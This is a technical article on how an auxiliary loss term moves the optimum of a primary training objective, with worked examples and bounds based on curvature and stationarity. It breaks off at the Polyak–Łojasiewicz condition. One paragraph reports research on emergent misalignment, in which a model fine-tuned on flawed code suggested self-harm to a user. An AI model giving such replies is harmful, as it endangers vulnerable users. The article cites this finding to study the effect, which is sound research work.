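# How an auxiliary loss shifts the optimum of a primary training objective, and when the shift can be bounded

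## The two losses, the weight between them, and three ways to measure the shift

In machine learning, an auxiliary loss is a term that developers add to the task loss, which measures how badly a model performs its main task. The task loss might measure how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text, while the auxiliary loss keeps the model's parameters small or its answers close to those of an earlier version. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the minimum of the sum generally differs from the minimum of either loss alone. How far it lies from the task loss's minimum, and how much the task loss rises as a result, depend on the weight of the auxiliary loss and the shapes of both losses.

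The two losses are not equally important. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki et al., 2018) treats a lower auxiliary loss as useful only to the extent that it improves performance on the main task. Developers who add a safety term usually also want that term to be low for its own sake. They may therefore accept the displacement, but they still need to know how large it is.

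### Notation

Write θ for the model's parameters, a list of numbers that can run to many billions. The primary loss f(θ) is the training loss whose minimum one wants, the auxiliary loss g(θ) is any further term, and the weight λ is a non-negative number that multiplies g. Training minimises the mixed loss

F(θ) = f(θ) + λg(θ).

A minimiser of a loss is a parameter setting where the loss is lowest. θ* is a minimiser of f, and θ_λ is a minimiser of F at weight λ. A loss can have several minimisers, and training a neural network may end at a local one, where the loss is lower than at nearby settings but not the lowest overall.

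The gradient ∇f(θ) is the list of f's slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way. The gradient is zero at a stationary point. When the parameters are unconstrained, every minimiser of a smooth loss is a stationary point, but so are maxima and saddle points. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along its eigenvector, a direction in parameter space. The curvature is large across a steep-sided valley and near zero along a flat floor.

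Some of the later material concerns models that learn from scores instead of examples. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are its answers to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores an action. Maximising the average reward is the same as minimising its negative, so the negative average reward serves as the primary loss.

The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value.

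Auxiliary terms come in a few common kinds:

- Weight decay penalises large parameters. In its classic form, the ridge regression of statistics, g is the squared length of the parameter vector, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* sets out.
- Load-balancing losses belong to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many sub-networks. They penalise uneven use of those experts.
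- KL penalties charge a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model.
- Calibration terms penalise a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.
- Safety data mixed into fine-tuning works as an auxiliary loss too. With one safety example for every ten task examples, training minimises the average task loss plus 0.1 times the average safety loss, up to a constant factor.

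### A one-dimensional example

Du and colleagues illustrate their update rule with a model that has a single parameter, and the same pair of losses shows the shift in full. Take f(θ) = (θ − 10)² and g(θ) = θ². The primary minimum is at θ* = 10 and the auxiliary minimum at 0. Setting the slope of the mixed loss to zero gives 2(θ − 10) + 2λθ = 0, hence

θ_λ = 10/(1 + λ).

The parameter shift, the distance between θ* and θ_λ, is 10λ/(1 + λ). The excess primary loss is f(θ_λ) − f(θ*) = 100λ²/(1 + λ)².

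| λ | Mixed minimum θ_λ | Parameter shift | Excess primary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.901 | 0.099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 9.091 | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Between the top two rows, λ grows tenfold, the parameter shift about ninefold, and the excess loss about 84-fold. For small λ, the shift grows like λ and the excess loss like λ². The excess loss grows with the square because f has zero slope at its minimum, so moving a small distance d away raises f by about half the curvature times d². Here the curvature is 2, and the increase is exactly d².

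With many parameters, the same arithmetic applies to each direction separately. *Geometric Analysis of L2 Regularization*, a set of lecture slides from Introduction to Machine Learning, treats a quadratic primary loss with the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, the penalty multiplies the coordinate of θ* by σ/(σ + λ). Coordinates along steep directions barely change, and those along directions with σ far below λ shrink almost to zero.

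Whether weight decay acts as a penalty of this sort depends on the optimiser. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that shrinking the parameters a little at every step is identical to adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to f under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. With the optimiser Lion, the fixed points of training are instead those of minimising f with every parameter kept between −1/λ and 1/λ. The paper's analysis suggests the same for AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, but does not establish convergence there. In the one-parameter example, this constraint leaves the minimum at 10 for every λ up to 0.1, and at λ = 1 it moves the minimum to 1, where the excess loss is 81.

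### What λ measures

A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the loss it multiplies. Replacing g with 100g and λ with λ/100 leaves the mixed loss unchanged. By default, the language models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) had a weight decay of 0.1, a load-balancing weight of 0.01, and a weight of 0.001 on a router z-loss, which penalises large raw scores to keep the arithmetic stable. *IMU-1* (2026) applies a z-loss to the model's output with a weight of 0.0001. One cannot tell from these figures alone which term moves the optimum most.

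Comparing auxiliary losses at equal λ can be misleading. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) varied the weight λ from 1 to 25 for three auxiliary losses. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the word error rate rose from 21.4% to 23.8%, while with two alternatives designed to tolerate wrong labels it stayed between 21.3% and 22.0%. These results don't show that the alternatives are less sensitive to λ, because the effective pressure from the auxiliary term differed more than tenfold between the losses at the same λ. Each figure also comes from a single run.

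One remedy is to set λ relative to the sizes of the two losses. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) multiplies a chosen factor by the ratio of the primary to the auxiliary loss on an initial batch, and reports similar benefits for any factor from 1 to 16. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the ratio of the losses does not determine how far the optimum shifts. Adding a constant to g changes the ratio but not the gradients, so the minima at a given λ stay the same. The balance also drifts during training. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slicing and Dicing* that loss terms change in magnitude at different rates, and that an auxiliary term that comes to dominate can harm the primary task.

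### Three measures of the shift

The example has one parameter and no inputs, so a formula relates the parameter shift to the excess primary loss. In a real model there are three things to measure: the parameter shift ‖θ_λ − θ*‖, the excess primary loss, and the change in behaviour on inputs outside the training data. A small value of one doesn't imply a small value of another.

The excess loss depends on curvature as well as on the size of the parameter shift. Suppose a quadratic loss has one steep direction with curvature σ = 2 and one nearly flat direction with σ = 0.001, and its minimum θ* has coordinate 10 along both. Under the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 0.1, the steep coordinate moves by 0.48 and adds 0.23 to the primary loss. The flat coordinate moves by 9.9, nearly all the way to zero, but adds only 0.05.

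The distance ‖θ_λ − θ*‖ can even be almost meaningless. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant therefore leaves the output nearly unchanged. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) describes how weight decay can keep shrinking these weights without a comparable change in the function the network computes, so judging by distance alone would greatly overestimate the change in the model. The shrinkage still alters gradients and curvature, and stronger decay was associated with more frequent spikes in the training loss.

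Conversely, different models can have equal losses. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with weight decay at several initial learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each step). The runs ended with the same training loss and parameter norm, so f, g, λ and the mixed loss were the same across runs, but their error on test images differed.

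A small change in parameters can alter behaviour even more on inputs unlike the training data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) reviews cases in which a small fine-tune on one narrow subject changed a model's behaviour generally. For instance, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Other researchers induced the effect by training only rank-1 adapters, about the smallest change one can make to a weight matrix, in a few layers. These cases show that a bound on parameter distance would give little assurance about behaviour. However, they compare models before and after fine-tuning, not θ* and θ_λ, so they do not show an auxiliary loss causing such a change.

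Measuring a change in behaviour requires a set of inputs and a measure of difference. A KL penalty supplies both, but in the version that Kaczér and colleagues test, the inputs are the fine-tuning data, so the penalty directly limits change only on those data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, computed the average KL divergence per token between language models that differ only in their random seed. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then the larger ones slowly converged again, while the smaller ones never did. A difference between a model trained with an auxiliary term and one trained without it is therefore evidence of a shift only if it exceeds the difference that a new seed produces.

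### Effects on speed and generalisation

An auxiliary term also changes how fast training proceeds and how well the result carries over to new data. Neither is a shift of the optimum, though all three enter the final test score. Let θ_T be the parameters at which training stops and L the expected loss on fresh data. Then

L(θ_T) − f(θ*) = [f(θ_λ) − f(θ*)] + [f(θ_T) − f(θ_λ)] + [L(θ_T) − f(θ_T)].

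The first bracket is the excess primary loss, which is never negative if θ* is a global minimiser. The second is the effect of stopping somewhere other than θ_λ, and the third is the generalisation gap between training data and fresh data. An auxiliary loss that increases the first bracket can still improve the total through its effect on the other two.

D'Angelo and colleagues find that in language-model training with about one pass over the data, weight decay acts as a change in the effective learning rate and lowers the training loss. The optimum of the penalised objective is worse on the primary loss, but the run makes more progress in the steps available. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, isolate this kind of effect in a model where the auxiliary loss does not move the minimiser. For linear networks with noisy labels and fully correlated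 tasks, their formula gives an error about 17% lower at λ ≈ 0.41 and no gain at λ = 1. The reduction comes entirely from gradient noise and the effective learning rate.

The measured shift also depends on when in training it is measured. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), runs with high weight decay on repeated data were well behind early in training but ahead by the end.

For generalisation, the clearest separation comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026). They trained hundreds of language models of up to a billion parameters, fitted a formula to the runs that saw each token once, and added a penalty term for the runs that repeated data. When every token was new, there was almost no generalisation gap, and stronger weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget. The fitted limit of the loss with unlimited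 data and model size rose from 1.84 at λ = 0.1 to 2.05 at λ = 1 and 2.79 at λ = 3. This rise is about as close as we can get to observing excess primary loss at this scale, though it is an extrapolation and starts from λ = 0.1, not zero. Over the same range, the coefficient that measures overfitting to repeated data fell by a factor of 29. With 250 million distinct tokens and a large enough compute budget, the models with λ = 1 did clearly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 20.3 against 23.1.

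Auxiliary losses other than weight decay can also lower validation loss. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combined strong weight decay with a next-token loss on randomly masked inputs, which lowered validation loss further than weight decay alone in models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The harm that Lovelace and colleagues measured on fresh data does not appear everywhere. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that at 20 training tokens per parameter, the best weight decay for pretraining loss was between 0.5 and 1, well above the default of 0.1. At 140 tokens per parameter, the default gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1. The results may disagree partly because AdamW shrinks the parameters at each step by λ times the learning rate, so the same λ has a different strength at a different learning rate. They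 may also disagree because a shorter run has more to gain from faster progress. In the longer runs, the model with decay 0.3 had a higher pretraining loss than the default but did best on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

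## What holds at every minimum of the mixed loss

### The two gradients cancel

If f and g are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained, the gradient of the mixed loss is zero at θ_λ. That gradient is ∇f + λ∇g, so

∇f(θ_λ) = −λ∇g(θ_λ).

This condition holds at every stationary point of F, including local and global minima. In the one-parameter example with λ = 0.1, the slopes of f and g at the mixed minimum are −1.818 and 18.18, so the weighted sum is −1.818 + 0.1 × 18.18 = 0.

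The primary loss therefore has a gradient of length λ‖∇g(θ_λ)‖ at θ_λ. Unless ∇g(θ_λ) is zero, training on the primary loss alone from θ_λ would move the parameters again. If ‖∇g‖ is at most G everywhere, the length of the primary gradient at θ_λ is at most λG.

For positive λ, either both gradients vanish or they point in opposite directions. A small step d changes f by about ∇f·d and g by about −(∇f·d)/λ, so to first order any step that lowers one loss raises the other. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) gives this argument for a weighted sum of two losses. Close to θ_λ, a step that lowers g by a small amount raises f by about λ times that amount. When the gradients are nonzero, a cosine of −1 between them is expected at the mixed minimum, although some update rules treat a negative cosine as a problem to correct during training.

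These gradients are averages over the whole training set. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (Jung, Kang and Han, 2026) distinguishes opposition between these averages from opposition on a single example, which rules out joint progress only on that example.

At θ* the primary gradient is zero, so the condition reduces to λ∇g(θ*) = 0. The primary optimum can therefore remain a minimum of F only if the auxiliary gradient is also zero there. In the example, g has slope 20 at θ* = 10, so every positive weight moves the minimum. Even when the auxiliary gradient is zero at θ*, a large enough λ can turn θ* from a minimum of F into a maximum if g has a maximum there.

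### Pareto optimality

A parameter setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting lowers one of the losses without raising the other. Every global minimiser θ_λ of F at positive λ is Pareto optimal. If some θ′ were at least as good as θ_λ on both losses and strictly better on one, f(θ′) + λg(θ′) would be below the minimum of F, which is impossible.

The proof assumes nothing about the shapes of the losses, and Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, work with objectives on an arbitrary set. The proof does need λ > 0, because at λ = 0 a minimiser of f may have the same primary loss as another setting where g is lower. For zero weights, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives only the weaker guarantee that no setting is strictly better on both losses.

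Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. In the one-parameter example, every θ from 0 to 10 is Pareto optimal, including the auxiliary minimum at 0, where the primary loss is 100. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a Pareto solution may still be unacceptable on a critical task.

The corresponding condition on gradients, Pareto stationarity, is weaker still. It holds at a setting if some weighted average of the two gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Dividing the stationarity condition by 1 + λ gives the weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), so every stationary point of F is Pareto stationary. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) recall in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* that every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, while the converse requires strictly convex losses. With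 merely convex losses, a point is Pareto stationary when no other setting has lower values of both losses. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and training them on several objectives generally converges to a Pareto stationary point, according to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

Some Pareto optimal settings are not global minima of F at any weight. Suppose that only three models are available, with these losses:

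| Model | f | g | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | λ |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6λ |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three are Pareto optimal, but B never has the lowest mixed loss. The minimum jumps from A to C as λ passes 1. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) notes that a weighted sum can have local minima in the region that contains no global minima, so a run that ends at a local minimum may reach a compromise that is not globally optimal for any λ.

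At λ = 1, A and C tie on F, but one has the lower f and the other the lower g. Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that such ties occur for at most countably many weights. For every other weight, all global minimisers of F have the same f and the same g. The weight therefore nearly always determines the two loss values, but it need not determine the parameters or the model's behaviour on new inputs.

### A bound on the excess primary loss

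Since θ_λ has the lowest mixed loss of all settings, it does at least as well as θ*:

f(θ_λ) + λg(θ_λ) ≤ f(θ*) + λg(θ*), and therefore

f(θ_λ) − f(θ*) ≤ λ[g(θ*) − g(θ_λ)].

The excess primary loss is at most λ times the improvement in the auxiliary loss. This value bound holds without any assumptions about curvature, convexity or even differentiability. Neither the bound nor the location of the mixed minimum changes if a constant is added to g, or if g is multiplied by a positive constant and λ is divided by the same constant. If f has several global minimisers, the inequality holds for each of them, and the one with the lowest g gives the tightest bound.

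Müller and Cayci (2024) apply the same argument to regularised rewards in Proposition 2.3 of *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Their auxiliary loss is the KL divergence of the policy from a reference policy, averaged over the situations the policy encounters. Because this loss is never negative, they drop g(θ_λ) from the bound, so the lost reward is at most λ times the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference. They note that the result holds for general regularisers. For the entropy and KL penalties they study, the bound is far from tight, since the lost reward becomes exponentially small as λ shrinks.

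Dropping g(θ_λ) is convenient, because λg(θ*) involves only a model trained without the auxiliary term. The cost is a much looser bound, as the one-parameter example shows:

| λ | Excess primary loss | Value bound | λg(θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0197 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.826 | 1.74 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Here the value bound is exactly 2 + λ times the excess, or about twice the excess when λ is small. The simplified bound is about 100 times the excess at λ = 0.01, because it shrinks in proportion to λ while the excess shrinks like λ².

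The factor of two is not peculiar to this example. Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, show that the minimum value of F is a concave function of the weight, and that its slope, wherever it has one, is g at the minimiser. Adding up this slope from weight 0 to weight λ gives an exact formula:

f(θ_λ) − f(θ*) = ∫₀^λ [g(θ_s) − g(θ_λ)] ds.

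On a graph of g(θ_s) against the weight s, the excess is the area between the curve and the level g(θ_λ) below it. The value bound is the area of the rectangle that encloses this region. If g(θ_s) falls in nearly a straight line, the region is roughly a triangle, so the excess is about half the bound.

The bound can also be exact. With models A, B and C, the auxiliary loss stays at 1 until λ reaches 1 and then drops to 0. When λ is just above 1, the excess primary loss is 1 and the bound is slightly more than 1. So without further assumptions about f and g, no fixed fraction of the bound is itself a valid bound.

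The same kind of comparison limits the auxiliary loss. Let θ_g be a minimiser of g. Because F(θ_λ) ≤ F(θ_g),

g(θ_λ) − g(θ_g) ≤ [f(θ_g) − f(θ*)]/λ.

At every minimum of the mixed loss, the auxiliary loss exceeds its own minimum by at most a constant divided by λ. *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) bounds the size of a penalised regression's coefficients in a similar way, by comparing the fitted solution with one whose coefficients are all zero.

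### Raising the weight

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be global minimisers of F at weights λ₁ < λ₂, with primary losses f₁ and f₂ and auxiliary losses g₁ and g₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

f₁ + λ₁g₁ ≤ f₂ + λ₁g₂ and f₂ + λ₂g₂ ≤ f₁ + λ₂g₁.

Rearranging both gives

λ₁(g₁ − g₂) ≤ f₂ − f₁ ≤ λ₂(g₁ − g₂).

The left end cannot exceed the right end, so g₁ − g₂ ≥ 0, and therefore f₂ − f₁ ≥ 0. This means that as the weight grows, the primary loss cannot fall and the auxiliary loss cannot rise. Fornasier and colleagues prove this without assuming convexity, and extend the result for g to cases where F has no minimiser.

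The inequalities also imply that when λ increases, the ratio of the rise in primary loss f to the fall in auxiliary loss g lies between the old and new weights. In the one-parameter example, going from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1 raises f by 24.2 and lowers g by 57.6, a ratio of 0.42.

By monotonicity, if the primary training loss falls when λ rises in real training runs, at least one of the runs did not end at a global minimum of its mixed loss. This happened with the language models of D'Angelo and colleagues, in which weight decay lowered the training loss. The conclusion is the same if AdamW constrains the parameters instead of penalising them, as *Cautious Weight Decay* suggests, because a larger λ shrinks the permitted range, which cannot lower the minimum of f within it.

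### Local minima and unbounded losses

The value bound depends on a single comparison, F(θ_λ) ≤ F(θ*). If training stops at a setting θ whose mixed loss is within ε of the lowest possible, then

f(θ) − f(θ*) ≤ λ[g(θ*) − g(θ)] + ε.

For a neural network, ε is usually unknown, but a developer can train a second model on f alone and compare the mixed loss of the two models. If the second model's mixed loss is lower, the first model is not at the global minimum of the mixed loss, and its extra primary loss is larger than λ times its gain on g.

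At a local minimum that is not global, the excess primary loss can be arbitrarily large. Even at λ = 0, where the bound would be zero, training can settle at a local minimum with a much higher loss than the global one. Only the stationarity condition and its consequences still hold. The primary gradient has length λ‖∇g‖ and points opposite to the auxiliary gradient.

The bound can be vacuous if the auxiliary loss g is unbounded. With a KL penalty, g(θ*) is infinite if the optimal policy takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy. If g has no lower bound, the mixed loss may have no minimum. Fornasier and colleagues construct a primary loss on θ ≥ 0 whose slope rises towards 1 without reaching it, and pair it with g = −θ. At any weight of 1 or more, the mixed loss keeps falling as θ goes to infinity.

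The value bound also does not limit the parameter shift, since two distant parameter settings can have nearly the same primary loss. With more structure, a difference in loss can limit a difference in behaviour. For least-squares regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* bounds the mean squared difference between the predictions at two penalty weights by the difference in primary loss. This is possible because the squared loss is curved in the predictions.

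### Whether training reaches a stationary point

In theory, gradient descent gets close to satisfying the stationarity condition. Hu and colleagues measure distance from Pareto stationarity as the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For smooth, non-negative losses and a suitable step size, their results imply that full gradient descent on a fixed mixture brings this measure below a constant times 1/√T at least once in T steps.

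For some networks, however, F has no stationary point. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove this for weight decay combined with normalisation layers. Rescaling the weights before such a layer does not change f, so ∇f has no component along those weights. The gradient of the weight decay term points along them. The two gradients are therefore perpendicular and cannot cancel, so F keeps falling as the weights shrink. Practical networks add a small constant to the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. Stationary points then exist, but only where a layer's inputs are about as small as that constant, and the curvature there is very large. *Weight-norm Criticality* notes that practical Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not strictly insensitive to rescaling, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

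Measured gradients often fail to shrink during training. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) computed gradients over the full training data. With good optimisers, the gradients shrank for a classifier of small images and for the language model BERT. They hardly shrank for GPT-2 and grew for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, even though both models were still improving.

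In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) shows the gradient norm more than doubling towards the end of a 120-million-parameter language model's training run, and attributes the rise to weight decay. In a normalised layer under SGD, the ratio of gradient length to weight length settles near √(2λ/γ), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and γ is the learning rate, so the ratio tends to grow as the schedule lowers γ. For an ImageNet classifier with λ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.1, the measured ratios converged to the predicted value of 0.045. At a stationary point, the ratio for the full gradient would be λ itself, or 0.0001. This comparison overstates the distance from stationarity because Defazio's gradients come from small batches and are noisy. Still, one cannot assume that the primary gradient at the end of a real run has length λ‖∇g‖.

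## How curvature limits the distance the minimum moves

The value bound does not limit how far the parameters move. To limit that distance, we also need to assume that f curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

### Strong convexity

A differentiable loss f is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if, for all settings θ and θ′,

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

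Such a loss rises above each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a parabola of curvature μ, and it has exactly one minimiser. When f has second derivatives, the condition means that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below μ at any θ. Swapping θ and θ′ and adding the two inequalities gives

[∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)]·(θ − θ′) ≥ μ‖θ − θ′‖²,

so the gradient changes by at least μ times the distance moved.

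Now suppose that g is convex, meaning that its curvature is never negative. The mixed loss F is then strongly convex with the same μ. Its gradient is zero at θ_λ. At θ*, where ∇f is zero, its gradient is λ∇g(θ*). Applying the last inequality to F at these two settings gives

μ‖θ* − θ_λ‖² ≤ λ∇g(θ*)·(θ* − θ_λ) ≤ λ‖∇g(θ*)‖ ‖θ* − θ_λ‖,

and dividing by the distance gives the curvature bound:

‖θ_λ − θ*‖ ≤ λ‖∇g(θ*)‖/μ.

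The right-hand side can be computed without knowing θ_λ. In the one-parameter example, f has curvature 2 and g has slope 20 at θ*, so the bound is 10λ. The true shift is 10λ/(1 + λ), which is nearly the same for small λ and half as large at λ = 1. The bound is too large because it leaves out the curvature of g. If g has curvature at least m everywhere, the denominator becomes μ + λm. In the example m = 2, and the bound is then exact.

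The constant in the bound depends on the proof. *Adaptive Accelerated Gradient Converging Methods under Holderian Error Bound Condition* (2016) bounds the shift caused by a linear perturbation by comparing loss values at the two minimisers. This proof uses the strong convexity of only one of the two losses, so its bound is twice as large as one that uses the strong convexity of both.

The auxiliary loss can also have kinks, like the lasso penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of d coefficients. *The Well Tempered Lasso* (2018) notes that the slope vector of this penalty has length at most √d, and that a least-squares loss is strongly convex with constant α² if α is the smallest singular value of the data matrix. By the same argument, the shift is then at most λ√d/α². For the same α, this bound is 100 times as large with 10,000 coefficients as with one.

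In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) infer a penalty from a trained model. They treat the model as the minimum of f plus an unknown penalty, and fit the penalty so that its gradient cancels ∇f there. For example, they estimate how strong a weight penalty would have the same effect as dropout, which switches off random units during training. To check the estimate, they retrain on f plus the fitted penalty and see whether the original parameters return. If the two gradients sum to a vector of length ε at the original model, and the new objective is μ-strongly convex, its minimum lies within ε/μ of that model. When μ is small, the bound allows a large distance even if the gradients nearly cancel. Rudoler and colleagues caution that a good fit alone does not establish recovery.

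### When the auxiliary loss curves downwards

An auxiliary loss computed from a neural network is rarely convex. Suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian falls below −ν, for some ν > 0. The curvature of F is then at least μ − λν, and for λ < μ/ν the same proof gives

‖θ_λ − θ*‖ ≤ λ‖∇g(θ*)‖/(μ − λν).

At larger weights, the downward curvature of g can cancel all the upward curvature of f. For example, if f = ½θ² and g = θ − ½θ², then μ = ν = 1 and g has slope 1 at θ* = 0. The minimum of F is at −λ/(1 − λ), so its distance from θ* equals the bound. This distance is 0.11 at λ = 0.1, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 99 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, F is a straight line and has no minimum.

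A similar threshold appears in bilevel optimisation, which looks for the best solution to one problem among the solutions to another. *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) combines the two objectives in a weighted sum and notes that the sum is strongly convex if the weight on the non-convex objective is small enough. The limit on that weight is the other objective's strong-convexity constant divided by the non-convex objective's largest absolute curvature.

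### The first-order formula

The curvature bound assumes that g pushes in the flattest direction of f. A sharper estimate comes from following the minimum as λ grows from zero. Along the way, θ_λ satisfies ∇f(θ_λ) + λ∇g(θ_λ) = 0. By the implicit function theorem, this equation defines a smooth path starting at θ* if the Hessian H of f at θ* is invertible. Differentiating the equation with respect to λ gives

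[∇²f(θ_λ) + λ∇²g(θ_λ)] dθ_λ/dλ + ∇g(θ_λ) = 0.

At λ = 0 the derivative is therefore −H⁻¹∇g(θ*), so for small λ

θ_λ − θ* ≈ −λH⁻¹∇g(θ*).

Near θ*, f rises by half of the squared displacement times the curvature. Inserting the displacement gives the excess primary loss:

f(θ_λ) − f(θ*) ≈ (λ²/2) ∇g(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇g(θ*).

Both formulas hold near any local minimum where all the curvatures are positive, even if f is not convex everywhere. They are exact if f is quadratic and g is linear.

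For example, take f = ½(100x² + 0.01y²), g = x + y and λ = 0.001. The minimum of f is at the origin, where g has the same slope in the x and y directions.

| Direction | Curvature of f | Shift | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.000000005 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

The flat direction accounts for nearly all of both the shift and the excess loss. With μ = 0.01 and ‖∇g‖ = √2, the curvature bound is 0.14, close to the true shift of 0.1. If g were x alone, the shift would be only 0.00001, but the bound would still be 0.1, 10,000 times too large.

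How small λ must be depends on how quickly the curvature changes. *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization* (Spokoiny, 2025) proves an explicit error bound for a smooth auxiliary loss when F is strongly convex. It predicts the shift using the curvature of the mixed loss, M = H + λ∇²g(θ*), in place of H. The bound uses √(uᵀMu) as the length of a displacement u. Suppose the predicted shift has length b, and τ bounds the third derivative of F near θ*, measured with the same length. If τb is at most 3/8, the prediction is off by at most (8/9)τb², which is at most a third of b. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) gives a version with different constants for perturbations of any form.

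Spokoiny uses the loss f = ½θ² − θ³/6 to show that constants of this kind are sharp. Its curvature decreases as θ grows. With the auxiliary loss g = −θ, the first-order formula predicts that the minimum shifts by λ. The true shift is 0.106 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 0.375, where the error is a third of the prediction. For λ ≥ 0.5, the combined loss has no local minimum.

### Weight decay, direction by direction

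For weight decay with g = ½‖θ‖², the gradient at θ* is θ*. Along a direction of curvature h, the first-order formula with H alone predicts that a coordinate will move toward zero by λ/h times its value. In flat directions, this would carry the coordinate well past zero, because the formula omits the penalty's own curvature. For a quadratic f, including that curvature gives the shrinkage factor h/(h + λ) introduced earlier, which is a special case of Spokoiny's formula for general quadratic penalties. The table shows the result for λ = 0.1 and a coordinate of 1.

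| Curvature h | Factor h/(h + λ) | True shift | First-order prediction | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.0041 |
| 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 100 | 0.0005 |

For a given coordinate of θ*, the excess loss is largest when the curvature in that direction equals λ, where it is λ/8 times the squared coordinate. The total excess loss over all directions is therefore at most λ‖θ*‖²/8. This bound holds for any quadratic f with no negative curvature, however flat f is, and is a quarter of the simplified value bound λg(θ*).

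The same kind of shrinkage appears for other losses. Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, study linear classifiers that separate two overlapping Gaussian classes, with about as many features as examples. For any smooth convex loss that meets their conditions, the penalised solution is close to a random vector multiplied by (λI + aC)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, C is the covariance of the data within each class and a is a number that depends on the loss. The average solution points in the ideal direction for classification when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty generally turns the average away from that direction but reduces the random variation around the average, so the classifier can make fewer errors on new data even though its parameters are biased.

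### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz bound

Bounding the excess primary loss does not require convexity. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition with constant μ > 0 if

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ[f(θ) − f(θ*)] for all θ.

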